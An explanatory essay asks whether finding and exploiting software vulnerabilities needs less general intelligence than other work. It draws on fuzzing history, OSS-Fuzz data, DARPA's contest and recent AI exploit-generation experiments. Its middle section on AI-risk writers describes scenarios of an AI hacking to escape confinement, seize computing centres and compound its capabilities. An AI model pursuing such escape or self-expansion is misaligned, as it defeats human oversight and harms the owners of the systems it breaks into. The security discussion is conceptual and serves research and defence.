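# Is finding software vulnerabilities easier for machines than general reasoning?

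## The claim that hacking needs less general intelligence

In computer security, hacking means finding flaws in software and using them to make a computer do what its owner meant to forbid. Engineers have been automating parts of that work for decades. Their crudest tools are fuzzers, which run a program on very many generated inputs and watch for crashes or other signs of error. Fuzzers work without any information about what the program is for, yet they have found serious flaws in software that millions of people use. Few people excel at this work, and their scarcity has created a market for attack tools. *Entries Tagged “hacking”*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, reproduces part of a news report which says that most countries that want powerful attack tools buy them because they lack the talent or infrastructure to build them.

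A program that does no reasoning can sometimes find vulnerabilities, which few humans do well. One possible explanation is that hacking needs less general intelligence than most skilled work, and that humans find it hard because it requires long, repetitive work and good recall, both of which suit machines. Another is that fuzzers and experts find different kinds of flaws. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that simple pattern matching can find flaws that sit in one place in the code, while automated tools are less effective at finding flaws that arise from an application's business rules or from many interactions between its components. If experts are paid mainly to find the flaws that tools miss, the success of fuzzers is weak evidence about how much intelligence hacking takes.

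If hacking needs less general intelligence, an AI system that plans badly and can't persuade people or do science could still break into computers, or help secure them, at an expert's level.

### From a bug to a deployed fix

A bug is a mistake in a program's specification or code. According to Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers*, modern applications generally contain hundreds if not thousands of bugs, most of them so obscure and inconsequential that users never encounter them. A few create security vulnerabilities.

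Suppose a program displays photographs with captions. Each photograph file contains a number, called the length field, that gives the length of the caption, followed by the caption. The programmer has reserved memory for 100 characters, but the program copies as many characters as the length field specifies without checking whether that number exceeds 100. For years every caption is short and nobody notices the mistake. Then the program opens a file whose length field is 5,000, and it writes 4,900 characters past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever it had stored there. The program most likely crashes.

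The bug is the missing check on the caption's length. It is also a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to forbid, because a stranger can send a photograph that alters memory they should not be able to change. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce a forbidden effect. Here it would be a photograph whose overlong caption makes the program run the sender's code instead of just crashing. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here it could be a single added comparison that rejects any caption longer than 100 characters. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the people who could write the patch don't know about it. Security workers also use the term for a flaw that somebody attacks before a fix exists.

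Making a computer safe from a programmer's mistake takes several kinds of work. One is discovery, which means finding a vulnerability in code without being told where it is. A fuzzer might stumble on the caption flaw by generating a file with a large number in the right place, and a careful reader of the code might notice that the comparison is missing. Someone then has to work out why the program crashed and whether an outsider could cause the crash or, if the flaw was suspected from reading the code, whether it is real. CSET observes that traditional automated tools require significant human expertise to configure, run and interpret. The tools' past results are therefore partly due to the people who operated them.

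Exploit development means turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit, and its difficulty varies widely. CSET points out that a few lines of code are often enough for simple flaws in web applications. Exploiting a flaw like the one in the photograph viewer, in a program written in an older language such as C, often requires controlling how the program arranges its memory. The protections that an exploit must get past operate while the program runs and do not appear in the vulnerable code. Defenders develop exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and can later help test the patch.

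Patching is often harder than the example suggests. CSET warns against what engineers call "patching the exploit", which means blocking one route to the flaw without fixing its cause. A hurried maintainer might reject files with a stated caption length of exactly 5,000 characters, though an attacker could still use 4,000, or might fix the caption field and miss the same mistake in the field for the photographer's name. A good patch closes every path to the flaw without breaking or noticeably slowing the rest of the program. It protects only the devices that receive it, so a copy that its owner never updates stays vulnerable long after the zero-day becomes public.

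Claims about "hacking" usually concern finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and writers do not always say which they mean. If an AI model builds an exploit from a published description of the caption flaw, that does not show whether it could have found the flaw in a million lines of code.

### Three readings of the claim

General ability is the part of an AI model's performance that is shared across many kinds of task. A model that does well at law, mathematics and programming has a lot of it, while a chess program has almost none. The claim that hacking needs less general intelligence can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

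Read literally, the claim is that hacking requires less general ability than other skilled work. CSET gives one reason to believe this. Most of the security flaws people discover each year are variants of known patterns, and wholly new classes of vulnerability are uncommon, so a language model's supposed lack of creativity may matter less in hacking than elsewhere. A model with weak results across many fields would support the claim if it discovered real vulnerabilities as experts do but failed at expert work in other professions. Finding that only the models with the greatest general ability discover such flaws, while smaller ones fail on the same code, would count against it. For a fair comparison, the weak model must find the flaw without a hint about where to look, and the other work must be about as hard for humans as the hacking is. Choosing that work is difficult because no common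 unit of difficulty covers both a browser exploit and a legal brief.

A separate claim is that machines reach expert level in hacking earlier than in other work. A timeline would settle this if people could agree on what expert level means in each field. It would show whether machines could find vulnerabilities at expert level years before they could do mathematics or engineering at that level. But even if they could, that would not show that hacking needs less general intelligence. Developers may have spent more on training models for hacking, or had better data to train them on; CSET finds no shortage of well-labelled data on software vulnerabilities. Hacking might also have come early because success is easy to recognise automatically.

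The strongest version of the claim is that a machine can be good at hacking without general ability. Fuzzers are the obvious evidence for this, though it is unclear how much of their success is due to their operators. Better evidence would be a specialised system that finds and exploits vulnerabilities in unfamiliar software without expert guidance, and can do little else. Success by a general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cannot support this version of the claim, because the model has the general ability that is supposed to be unnecessary. Evidence against it would be hacking scores that track general ability closely and over time across models, and specialised training that helps only models that are already capable in other ways.

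If a machine can hack with no general ability, then the level of general ability that hacking requires is low. The converse doesn't hold, because a task may require some general ability but less than surgery or diplomacy does. Neither claim determines when machines will be able to hack, since an easy skill can arrive late if nobody builds a machine for it.

### How writers on AI risk came to the idea

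In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far exceed human intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated hacking as a separate ability. He distrusted any single scale for such machines. He argued that someone who learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would still not know what it could do in practice, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that answered test questions and did little else well. He therefore listed six tasks that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking would let an AI steal money and computing power, hijack infrastructure, or escape from confinement.

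That separates the skills but does not claim that hacking is easy. Bostrom thought that building a machine with any one of the six "superpowers" appeared to be as hard as building general intelligence, and he left open whether a machine could have some of them for long without the rest. He also set the bar far above a human expert's ability. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* explains that a superpower has to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom's doubt therefore counts against narrow machines that can out-hack the whole world, but it leaves open whether a narrow machine could match a good professional.

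In February 2018, the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala argued in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be dangerous without being superintelligent. The usual argument that a superintelligence could take over the world assumes that it would have whatever abilities a takeover needs. Sotala considered an AGI that had only those abilities. He suggested social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates for these "crucial capabilities", and warned that a preoccupation with superintelligence might lead people to overlook a "dumb" AGI that had them. How much capability would be dangerous depends on the defences against it, so there is no fixed threshold of intelligence. In the abstract of the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala wrote that crucial capabilities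 could emerge anywhere on the path from near-term "narrow AI" to superintelligence.

In a chapter that appeared in Polish translation as Sotala (2024), Sotala argues that catastrophic damage probably does not require superhuman ability, and he cites attacks that humans had already carried out. The WannaCry worm of 2017 infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care. Malicious software disconnected three substations of the Ukrainian power grid and left about half the homes in a region of some 1.3 million people without electricity. These cases are good evidence that human-level skill can do great harm. But people with ordinary general intelligence planned and built all of the attacks, so the cases don't show that less than human intelligence would have been enough, and Sotala's argument has little bearing on how much ability hacking takes.

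In an AI Alignment open thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, dated 4 August 2019 on the mirror site GreaterWrong, a participant described an AI that breaks into somebody else's computing centre, expands onto the machines there, and uses the added capability to attack better-defended centres. An AI with too low a chance of success would probably be caught and destroyed, so few would try. The participant proposed that AI capabilities would therefore jump when the strategy first became likely to work, because the gains would then compound. Sotala replied that enough hacking skill to start this process would be one of his crucial capabilities.

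Others in the thread doubted the scenario. Slightly weaker AI systems might already have hacked the easy targets, which would make the jump more gradual, and the operators of the first centre might notice the intrusion and shut it down before the AI reached a second. The scenario also doesn't show that hacking needs less general intelligence. It needs a sharp threshold in the success of attacks, and an AI excellent at everything would cross that threshold just as well as one excellent only at hacking.

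In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier (2021) predicted that AI would find vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems as well as in software, and exploit them at unprecedented speed and scale. He wrote that this "requires no far-future science fiction technology". His forecast is about how soon AI will hack, and it does not compare hacking with other skilled work. One part of it counts against the claim that hacking needs less general intelligence, since finding loopholes in a political system would seem to require rather broad knowledge.

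Hacking in particular might suit machines if its goals can be clearly specified and its results verified. Whether they can came up in the debate over a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, which argued that people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals could hold their own against an AI that pursued long-term ones. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that even short-term goals can be hard to specify. Using cyberwarfare as her example, she asked how one would define "to hack" or "to prevent from hacking". Barak answered that hacking is "a fairly well-specified endeavor". People catalogue, score and classify vulnerabilities, and others can verify what a hacker produces, which is a vulnerability together with exploit code.

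Kosoy granted that hacking looked like an especially bad example for her purpose, but she kept to her point. She argued that to prove a program secure, someone must first state formally everything it should and should not do. For realistic software this would take enormous effort, and the proof would still miss an attack on the hardware if its mathematical model assumed ideal hardware. Both of them seem to be right, but about different tasks, since an attacker has to produce only one forbidden effect, which a test can confirm, while a defender wants assurance about every possible input.

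Barak's remark is about specification, and he did not conclude from it that hacking takes little intelligence. A mathematical proof can be routine to check even when it was hard to find. A reliable check does let a machine try many times, keep what works and learn from the result, and the security researchers Thomas Ptacek and Sean Heelan have since made fuller arguments based on features of the task like this one. Reliable checking directly supports the claim about dates, but it supports the other two readings only to the extent that repeated attempts can substitute for understanding.

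The exchange also raised the questions of whether finding a flaw in a system is easier than designing a system without any, and whether automated discovery helps attackers more than defenders. Barak doubted that attackers would benefit more, because he expected both sides to have the same tools.

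## Arguments from the structure of the task

Barak's observation that others can verify what a hacker produces became part of a larger argument in March 2026. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Thomas Ptacek (2026) predicted that a large share of serious vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would soon consist of pointing an AI agent at a program's source code and asking for zero-days. An agent is an AI model that can open files, run programs and act on the results. Ptacek had found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years. He based his forecast as much on the nature of the work as on what AI models had already done.

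One of his examples is fonts. The code that draws letters on a screen is complicated and dull, but it handles data from strangers, so people who broke into browsers had to learn how font libraries arrange their memory. He compares this to the organic chemistry that a future doctor must pass and will never care about again. Few skilled people would go to such trouble for a less valuable target, and he thinks printers, routers and databases owed much of their safety to this lack of attention. He estimates that researchers spent only a fifth of their working hours on computer science and the rest on what he calls "jigsaw puzzles".

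Ptacek argues that language models suit these puzzles because training has already given them a wide knowledge of source code and of every documented class of bug. Researchers find vulnerabilities by matching code against those classes and then solving constraints, which means working out whether any input can reach the suspect line with harmful values. In the photograph viewer, the match is code that copies a caption without checking its length, and the constraint is that no earlier line rejects a long caption. Running an exploit shows whether it works. An agent also doesn't get bored, so it can keep searching for as long as someone pays to run it.

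Part of Ptacek's evidence came from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, whose team had used the company's Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini's harness, the software that gives the model files and repeated attempts, was a short script. It started a new run of the model from each source file in a project and later had the model check its own reports. Ptacek puts the success rate of this procedure at almost 100%.

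The premise about knowledge seems sound, but it makes tests on published flaws hard to interpret. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, gave agents working copies of real applications with known flaws, after removing product names and other identifying details. On a set of 20 flaws, the agents succeeded in 21.25% of attempts, and in 40.83% when the researchers restored the names. In about a quarter of the runs with names, the agents mentioned past or suspected vulnerabilities in the product. An agent can't remember a zero-day, though it can still use what it knows about similar code.

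The premise that agents never tire is truer of Carlini's script than of the model it runs. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) gave an agent up to 200 steps for each of 30 web application audits. The agent used 59 steps on average, and in 24 of the audits it stopped because it declared itself finished. A script that restarts the model at every file keeps the search going when the model might otherwise stop.

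### Search and checking

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), Sean Heelan asks when computing power, rather than the number of hackers an organisation employs, would limit what it can break into. He gives two conditions. First, an agent must be able to search the possible solutions without human help, which requires suitable tools and enough ability to make sensible choices. Second, it must have a fast and accurate way to check automatically whether an attempt succeeded. He thinks exploit development meets both conditions because an exploit exists to do something the program forbids, and a test can show whether it did.

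Heelan tried this on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages. He gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS and asked for exploits in six scenarios with different goals and defences. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most tasks took less than an hour. He allowed each run 30 million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The hardest task, which he gave to GPT-5.2, combined several modern defences. The model solved it in a little over three hours using 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, or about $150 including the others he ran in parallel.

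The zero-day had no public exploit for the models to copy. But Heelan told them about the vulnerability, so the experiment measures exploit development and not discovery, although an earlier agent of his, also built on Opus 4.5, had found it. He warns that the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as the one he tested. Still, as the tasks got harder, he could keep getting solutions by using more tokens, and he ran out of budget before he reached the limit of what the models could do.

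Heelan's third consideration is whether the agent can find the whole solution offline before using it. Exploit development usually allows this, since an attacker can fail repeatedly on a private copy of the program without anyone noticing. An agent can't work this way when it moves through a company's network, maintains its access and copies data out. It has to explore the real network, where a single wrong action may reveal it and end the search. Heelan compares this to keeping large websites running, where one mistake can delete the production database. He would find it odd if models that can automate that engineering proved unable to do this kind of hacking, but he says his experiments give less information about it. The argument from checking is therefore stronger for finding and exploiting flaws than for "hacking" in the sense of a complete intrusion.

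The quality of AI bug reports shows the value of a checker. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people in 2025 typically asked a chatbot to read a file and describe its bugs, and most of the resulting reports were worthless. Agents that run the code can discard a suspected bug if it doesn't cause a crash. Models also improved over the same period, so feedback was not the only change, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also treat it as very important in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool called Address Sanitizer, which detects forbidden uses of memory, separates real errors from imagined ones. They sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all proved real. Because they focused on memory errors, some of the best-known results concern the kind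 of flaw that is easiest to check.

People are still needed to check vulnerabilities, even with automatic checks. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026, and that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 to be real. Anthropic said the rest were still waiting because of a shortage of people.

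### Undocumented techniques and layered defences

Ptacek asked experienced researchers about his forecast, and none disagreed with its direction. The one he considers the smartest expected agents to generate working zero-days in practically everything, but only as variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and models may be unable to reinvent them. Ptacek grants that this leaves room for human research at the highest level, but replies that most exploit development isn't new science and that the findings with the greatest effect in his career tended to be boring.

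Heelan's hardest task bears slightly on this question. GPT-5.2's solution was new to him and he could not find it described online, though he wouldn't be surprised if professionals knew it and had not written it down. Otherwise the exploits relied on known gaps in the defences, as human exploits usually do.

Another friend, at a large vendor, told Ptacek that layered defences would keep exploits difficult even after agents had made vulnerabilities easy to find. For example, a browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area that an attacker must escape before reaching the rest of the computer. Ptacek expects agents to treat several layers as the same problem repeated. Later tests partly support him. In *ExploitGym*, a test of exploit development, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 vulnerabilities and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Models still succeeded in a non-trivial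 share of cases with widely used defences switched on.

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, held up better against attacks from outside. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many memory flaws in it that a stranger could trigger over a network, but could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. The model did better from an ordinary user's account on the same machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain more control than the account allowed. They conclude that defences which mainly make an attack tedious may become considerably weaker, while defences that impose a hard barrier remain important. The strength of the vendor's objection therefore depends on how much of a program's protection came from making attacks tedious.

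### What Rice's theorem rules out

An older objection comes from the theory of computation: no tool can read any program and always answer correctly whether that program would ever write outside its reserved memory. If such a tool existed, it could also determine whether any program P ever finishes. For any P, we could build a new program that runs P in a simulation, where P can do no damage, and then deliberately writes outside its own memory if P finishes. The new program has the bug exactly when P finishes, so checking it for the bug would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

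Schwartzbach's *Lecture Notes on Static Analysis* uses the same trick to show that no tool can always tell whether a variable keeps the same value. Both results are cases of Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no automatic method can answer a question about program behaviour correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in principle examine every possible state, but there are far too many states for this to help.

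CSET correctly describes the theorem as a limit on vulnerability discovery that persists even with AI, but the limit applies only to a tool that must always answer and always be right. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* sets out the alternatives. A tool that considers more behaviour than the program can produce may raise false alarms but misses nothing of the kind it looks for. One that considers only part of the real behaviour, as testing does, avoids false alarms but may miss bugs. Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic formalises the second approach. *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* (Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues, 2025) explains that every bug reported by a tool built on such a logic is one the program can actually reach.

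Someone looking for a vulnerability can miss some flaws, unlike a designer who has to exclude them all. The theorem also applies to any fixed procedure a human expert might follow, so it is no reason to think hacking is harder or easier for machines than for people.

A checker doesn't make the search short, however. A tool could try every possible input and would eventually reach one that causes a crash, if there is one. But a file of only 1,000 bytes can have about 10<sup>2408</sup> different contents, so the tool has to choose which inputs to try. Fuzzers choose with little understanding of the program, and each new flaw takes more computing to find as the easy ones run out. Language models choose using the kind of knowledge that Ptacek describes. If intelligence matters in finding flaws that a machine can check, it matters mainly in narrowing the search to a practical size.

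### Logic flaws and the problem of intent

Some vulnerabilities have no ready-made checker. Suppose a company's website lets customers view their invoices. The program checks that a visitor has logged in, then displays the requested invoice without checking whose it is, so one customer can read another's. The program does not crash or misuse its memory, and the page looks like any other invoice. Duarte and colleagues, who use this example, point out that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents.

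AddressSanitizer works on very different programs because none of them should write outside their memory. No comparable rule determines who may read an invoice, so finding a mistake there requires knowing what the company meant to allow. If a program shows an invoice to the wrong person, engineers call the mistake a logic flaw, because the program does something its owner did not intend without breaking any rule of the programming language.

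People can build a checker for a particular logic flaw once they know the rule it breaks. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a study of patches written by AI models, used planted marker text to detect unauthorized reads and inspected the database to detect unauthorized changes. The study also needed a test for each flaw to confirm that legitimate users kept their access, because some patches denied access to everybody. Building these checks required knowledge of the application that a crash detector does not need.

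Conventional tools do very badly on such flaws. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published cases in which web applications failed to enforce who may see or do what. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used programs that scan source code with rules written in advance, found none of them, although Semgrep alone raised 6,398 warnings about the same code. An agent built on the AI model MiniMax-2.5 found 3 when left to explore freely, and the same model found 19 with the researchers' ABSENTIA harness. The harness lists the requests that an application accepts, and the model infers a rule for each one and looks for a request that would break it. A second AI model confirmed about half of the harness's reports, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample.

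Most of that improvement came from thoroughness. Making the agent examine the requests one at a time raised the number of flaws it found from 3 to 18, before the step of inferring explicit rules and trying to break them was added. When it was left free, the agent had often failed to read the relevant code. But for 8 of the 11 flaws that the full system missed, it located the right part of the program and did not detect the problem.

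Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a wider set of 132 logic flaws. The best of six agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of its attempts, and all six together solved 63 of the flaws. The most common cause of failure, in about 35% of unsuccessful attempts, was that the agent did not identify what each user should be prevented from doing. In one application, for example, a user who could only read a project should not have been able to obtain a release before it was published. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in that application but did not identify that the release was unpublished.

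More computation helped little. The researchers picked ten flaws that had defeated all six agents, added stronger models, and raised the limits on each attempt from 20 minutes and $5 to 60 minutes and $50. Of 160 planned attempts, 8 succeeded, and 5 of those finished within the old limits. Heelan's experience with QuickJS was quite different, though choosing only unsolved flaws made a poor result more likely here. The model companies' safeguards also blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

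A capable model can infer some of the missing intent. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code should do from what it does, and that it found several ways past the login checks of web applications. They acknowledge that they cannot confirm these flaws with the near-perfect reliability they had for memory errors. Login pages also have much the same purpose everywhere, whereas the rule about unpublished releases is specific to one application. Inferring such a rule requires some understanding of how people and organisations work, which looks more like general ability than like matching code against known bugs.

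### Other work with and without a checker

Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI system for a task is proportional to how easy the results are to verify. Training is easier when people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the outcome tracks quality closely, and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. A test of an exploit has all of these properties except perhaps the last. Such a test can therefore help both when developers train a model and when an agent searches for a solution.

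Choosing a product strategy has almost none of these properties. A company may wait years to learn whether a product succeeds, and it cannot release a different one into the same market to compare. Its managers may not agree afterwards on what counted as success. An agent could quickly propose a thousand strategies but would have no reliable way to discard the bad ones.

Mathematics is a better test of the explanation because software can check its proofs, and the subject is widely thought to require considerable intelligence. A program called Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof by the company's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a Lean version. In July of that year, the mathematician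 Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* had discussed an example, found with an AI model's help, that disproves a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Tao noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Ease of checking explains machines' record in hacking and mathematics better than the idea that hacking needs little intelligence. If hacking had come early because it needs little intelligence, research mathematics should have come much later, but it came within months of Mythos Preview's zero-days. It also takes little reasoning to see that customers should not read each other's invoices, yet agents find logic flaws of this kind hard to detect, as one would expect if checking matters more. This comparison is rough, since Duarte and colleagues used a cheaper model than Mythos Preview and much of their agent's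 trouble was incomplete reading.

Even when a task's results are easy to check, a model needs the ability to produce them. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits, although the results were no easier to check.

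Work that is hard for people may not be hard for machines, so the small number of people who can hack, which was part of the original intuition, does not show that hacking is hard in general. The same team describe a relatively simple flaw that let a stranger take full control of some computers running the FreeBSD operating system. People had overlooked it for 17 years, perhaps because everyone assumed that somebody had already checked the file. Few experts have the patience to read every file, but a harness can get this done cheaply. Conversely, a clerk who has never written a program knows that one customer should not see another's invoice, but the agent that Duarte and colleagues left to explore on its own missed 27 of 30 flaws of that general kind.

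## What fuzzers find without understanding the program

A fuzzer can keep trying inputs and checking the results, but it has almost no general ability, so its record shows how far search can get without it. The idea for fuzzing came when a researcher logged in to his workstation from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain added stray characters to what he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed standard programs.

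Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed up on the accident with an experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program called fuzz that generated up to 100,000 random characters at a time, and fed its output to 88 standard Unix programs, including text editors, compilers and a mail program. A script detected crashes by checking for the file that Unix leaves behind when a program crashes. The researchers also counted programs that got stuck, but did not check whether the remaining programs produced correct output.

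Between 24% and 33% of the programs crashed or got stuck on each of the six systems they tested fully. A system that IBM had tested commercially did little better than the rest, with 12 failures among 49 programs. One of the most common causes was writing past the end of reserved memory, the same mistake as in the photograph viewer. Random typing also exposed a fault in a command shell, which copied the user's text into an error message and then interpreted parts of it as formatting instructions.

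The researchers said only that some of these crashes might point to security holes. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Miller and other colleagues repeated the experiment thirty years later. Random input still caused failures in 9 of 74 programs on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on MacOS, mostly because of the same kinds of mistake.

### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

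Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects a photograph, because it rejects them at the first check. Modern fuzzers such as AFL and LibFuzzer get further by recording which parts of the code each input runs. They repeat a simple loop:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, which at the start may contain a few ordinary photographs.
2. It changes the input at random, for example by altering a byte or deleting a section.
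3. It runs the program on the result and records which branches the program takes. A branch is one of the directions in which the code can continue after a test such as "is this file a photograph?"
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for an engineer. If the input reached a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it usually throws the input away.

When a changed photograph gets past one check, the fuzzer changes it further to get past the next. Böhme and Cadar explain in *Fuzzing* (2020) that this feedback lets the fuzzer reach gradually deeper into the code.

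The loop stalls when a check doesn't reveal partial progress. Suppose the viewer reads a caption only if four particular bytes, called a magic value, come before it. If the viewer compares all four bytes at once, a file with three of them right takes the same branch as a file with none right, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it. Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion values, so even a fuzzer that changed only those bytes and ran the program 1,000 times a second would need about 50 days on average to find the right one.

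If the viewer instead compared the bytes one at a time, with a branch for each, the fuzzer could keep each correct byte as it found it. It would need about 256 attempts per byte, or 1,024 in all, which takes about a second. Both versions accept the same files. A programmer reading either version would copy the magic value from the code, and engineers often give a fuzzer a dictionary of such values.

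Symbolic execution finds the value without that help. It treats the input bytes as unknowns, like *x* in algebra, and records the conditions they must meet for the program to follow each path. In the viewer, the path to the caption flaw requires the four bytes to equal the magic value and the length field to exceed 100. A program called a constraint solver then almost immediately finds an input that meets both conditions.

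The number of paths can double at every branch, so thirty independent tests in a row produce more than a billion paths. A loop that treats two kinds of byte differently has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible paths through a file of 1,000 bytes, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. A tool therefore has to choose which paths to explore, much as a fuzzer has to choose inputs. Researchers have combined the methods so that a fuzzer does most of the exploring with little computation, and a solver finds inputs that pass the checks where the fuzzer gets stuck. The solver does reason, but only in a very narrow way, since it needs no information about what a photograph or a caption is.

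### Google's fuzzing service

The largest record of what fuzzers find comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service Google has run for open-source projects since 2016. By May 2025, it had helped people find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, count 1,320 projects in August 2025.

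OSS-Fuzz finds bugs most often in a project's first sessions. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. A session lasts around ten minutes by default, and most projects have one a day. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second did in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed around a median of 2.19% through thousands more. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) cites an earlier study by other researchers of 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports, which found that the rate of discovery fell over time in most projects.

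Much of the steady trickle after the first month may consist of new bugs rather than bugs deeper in the program. An earlier study of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs attributed 77% of them to recent code changes. Estimates of how long bugs survive also differ. One study found a median of 5 days from introduction to detection, while another found a median of 324 days from introduction to repair, even though developers usually fixed bugs within days of detection.

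For each project that joins OSS-Fuzz, somebody has to write a fuzzing target, a short program that passes the fuzzer's data to the code under test. A fuzzer can't find a flaw in code that its target never calls. Shirai and colleagues cite a study which found that the target's design caused 61.7% of the obstacles that kept fuzzers from reaching more code. They also describe the encryption library Mbed TLS, which fuzzers tested every day. Its code grew steadily over more than 2,000 coverage reports, but the number of lines the fuzzers ran hardly changed, so they tested a shrinking share of the library.

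### A contest without operators

In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a hacking contest in which machines competed without human help. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, more than 100 teams entered, and the systems of seven finalists competed in Las Vegas for nearly twelve hours. The systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest. They had to find flaws, patch their own copies, keep those copies running, and scan their opponents' machines for vulnerabilities.

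DARPA (2016) announced that the winner was Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure that combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Computerworld reports that Mayhem won even though it was disabled for most of the last 30 rounds. In such contests, it is sometimes better to do nothing while others get into trouble. Another system, Rubeus, lost ground after it issued a patch that slowed down the software it was protecting. According to TechBeacon, Mayhem was the only finalist that could weigh the risk of a patch against the loss of performance it would cause. Mayhem therefore won partly because its builders had given it good rules about when to act, which makes its victory weaker evidence of how well it found flaws.

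Mayhem then became the first machine to compete in Capture the Flag at the hacker conference DEF CON, where expert teams attack one another's software and defend their own. The organisers adopted the format of DARPA's contest so that Mayhem could take part. It finished last, although it was ahead of some human teams at times. One match is a small sample, but in it a machine that could do little besides find, exploit and patch software flaws was briefly competitive with some of the best people in the field.

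The contest also showed how hard it is to know what flaws a program contains. David Brumley, who led Mayhem's team, recalled in a 2026 talk that half of the hand-made challenges had contained unplanned vulnerabilities. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) puts the investment in the contest's design at $60 million. The designers had meant to plant particular flaws in small programs, but machines found others without information about those plans. The runner-up, Xandra, found one flaw that the designers did not know about.

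### Why new flaws cost exponentially more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how much extra machines would help fuzzers find new flaws. They ran AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then estimated the effect of using thousands of machines by rescaling their records, assuming that twice as many machines could run twice as many inputs a minute. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so it makes large-scale fuzzing look better than it would be in practice.

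One machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of known vulnerabilities, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute to expose the same set. But to find more vulnerabilities in a given time, the number of machines had to grow exponentially, because each additional vulnerability multiplied the number required by a roughly constant factor. In the network program Wireshark, the fuzzer AFL covered no more code in 45 minutes with 64 machines than with eight.

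The reason is that some flaws are very much rarer than others. Suppose a program's flaws come in groups of three, and that a random input is half as likely to trigger a flaw in each group as one in the group before. Twice as many machines run twice as many inputs in a day, which is just enough to make the next group as easy to find as the previous one was. Each doubling therefore adds about three flaws:

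| Machines | Flaws found in a day beyond those one machine finds | Time to find one machine's daily haul again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 hours |
| 2 | 3 | 12 hours |
| 4 | 6 | 6 hours |
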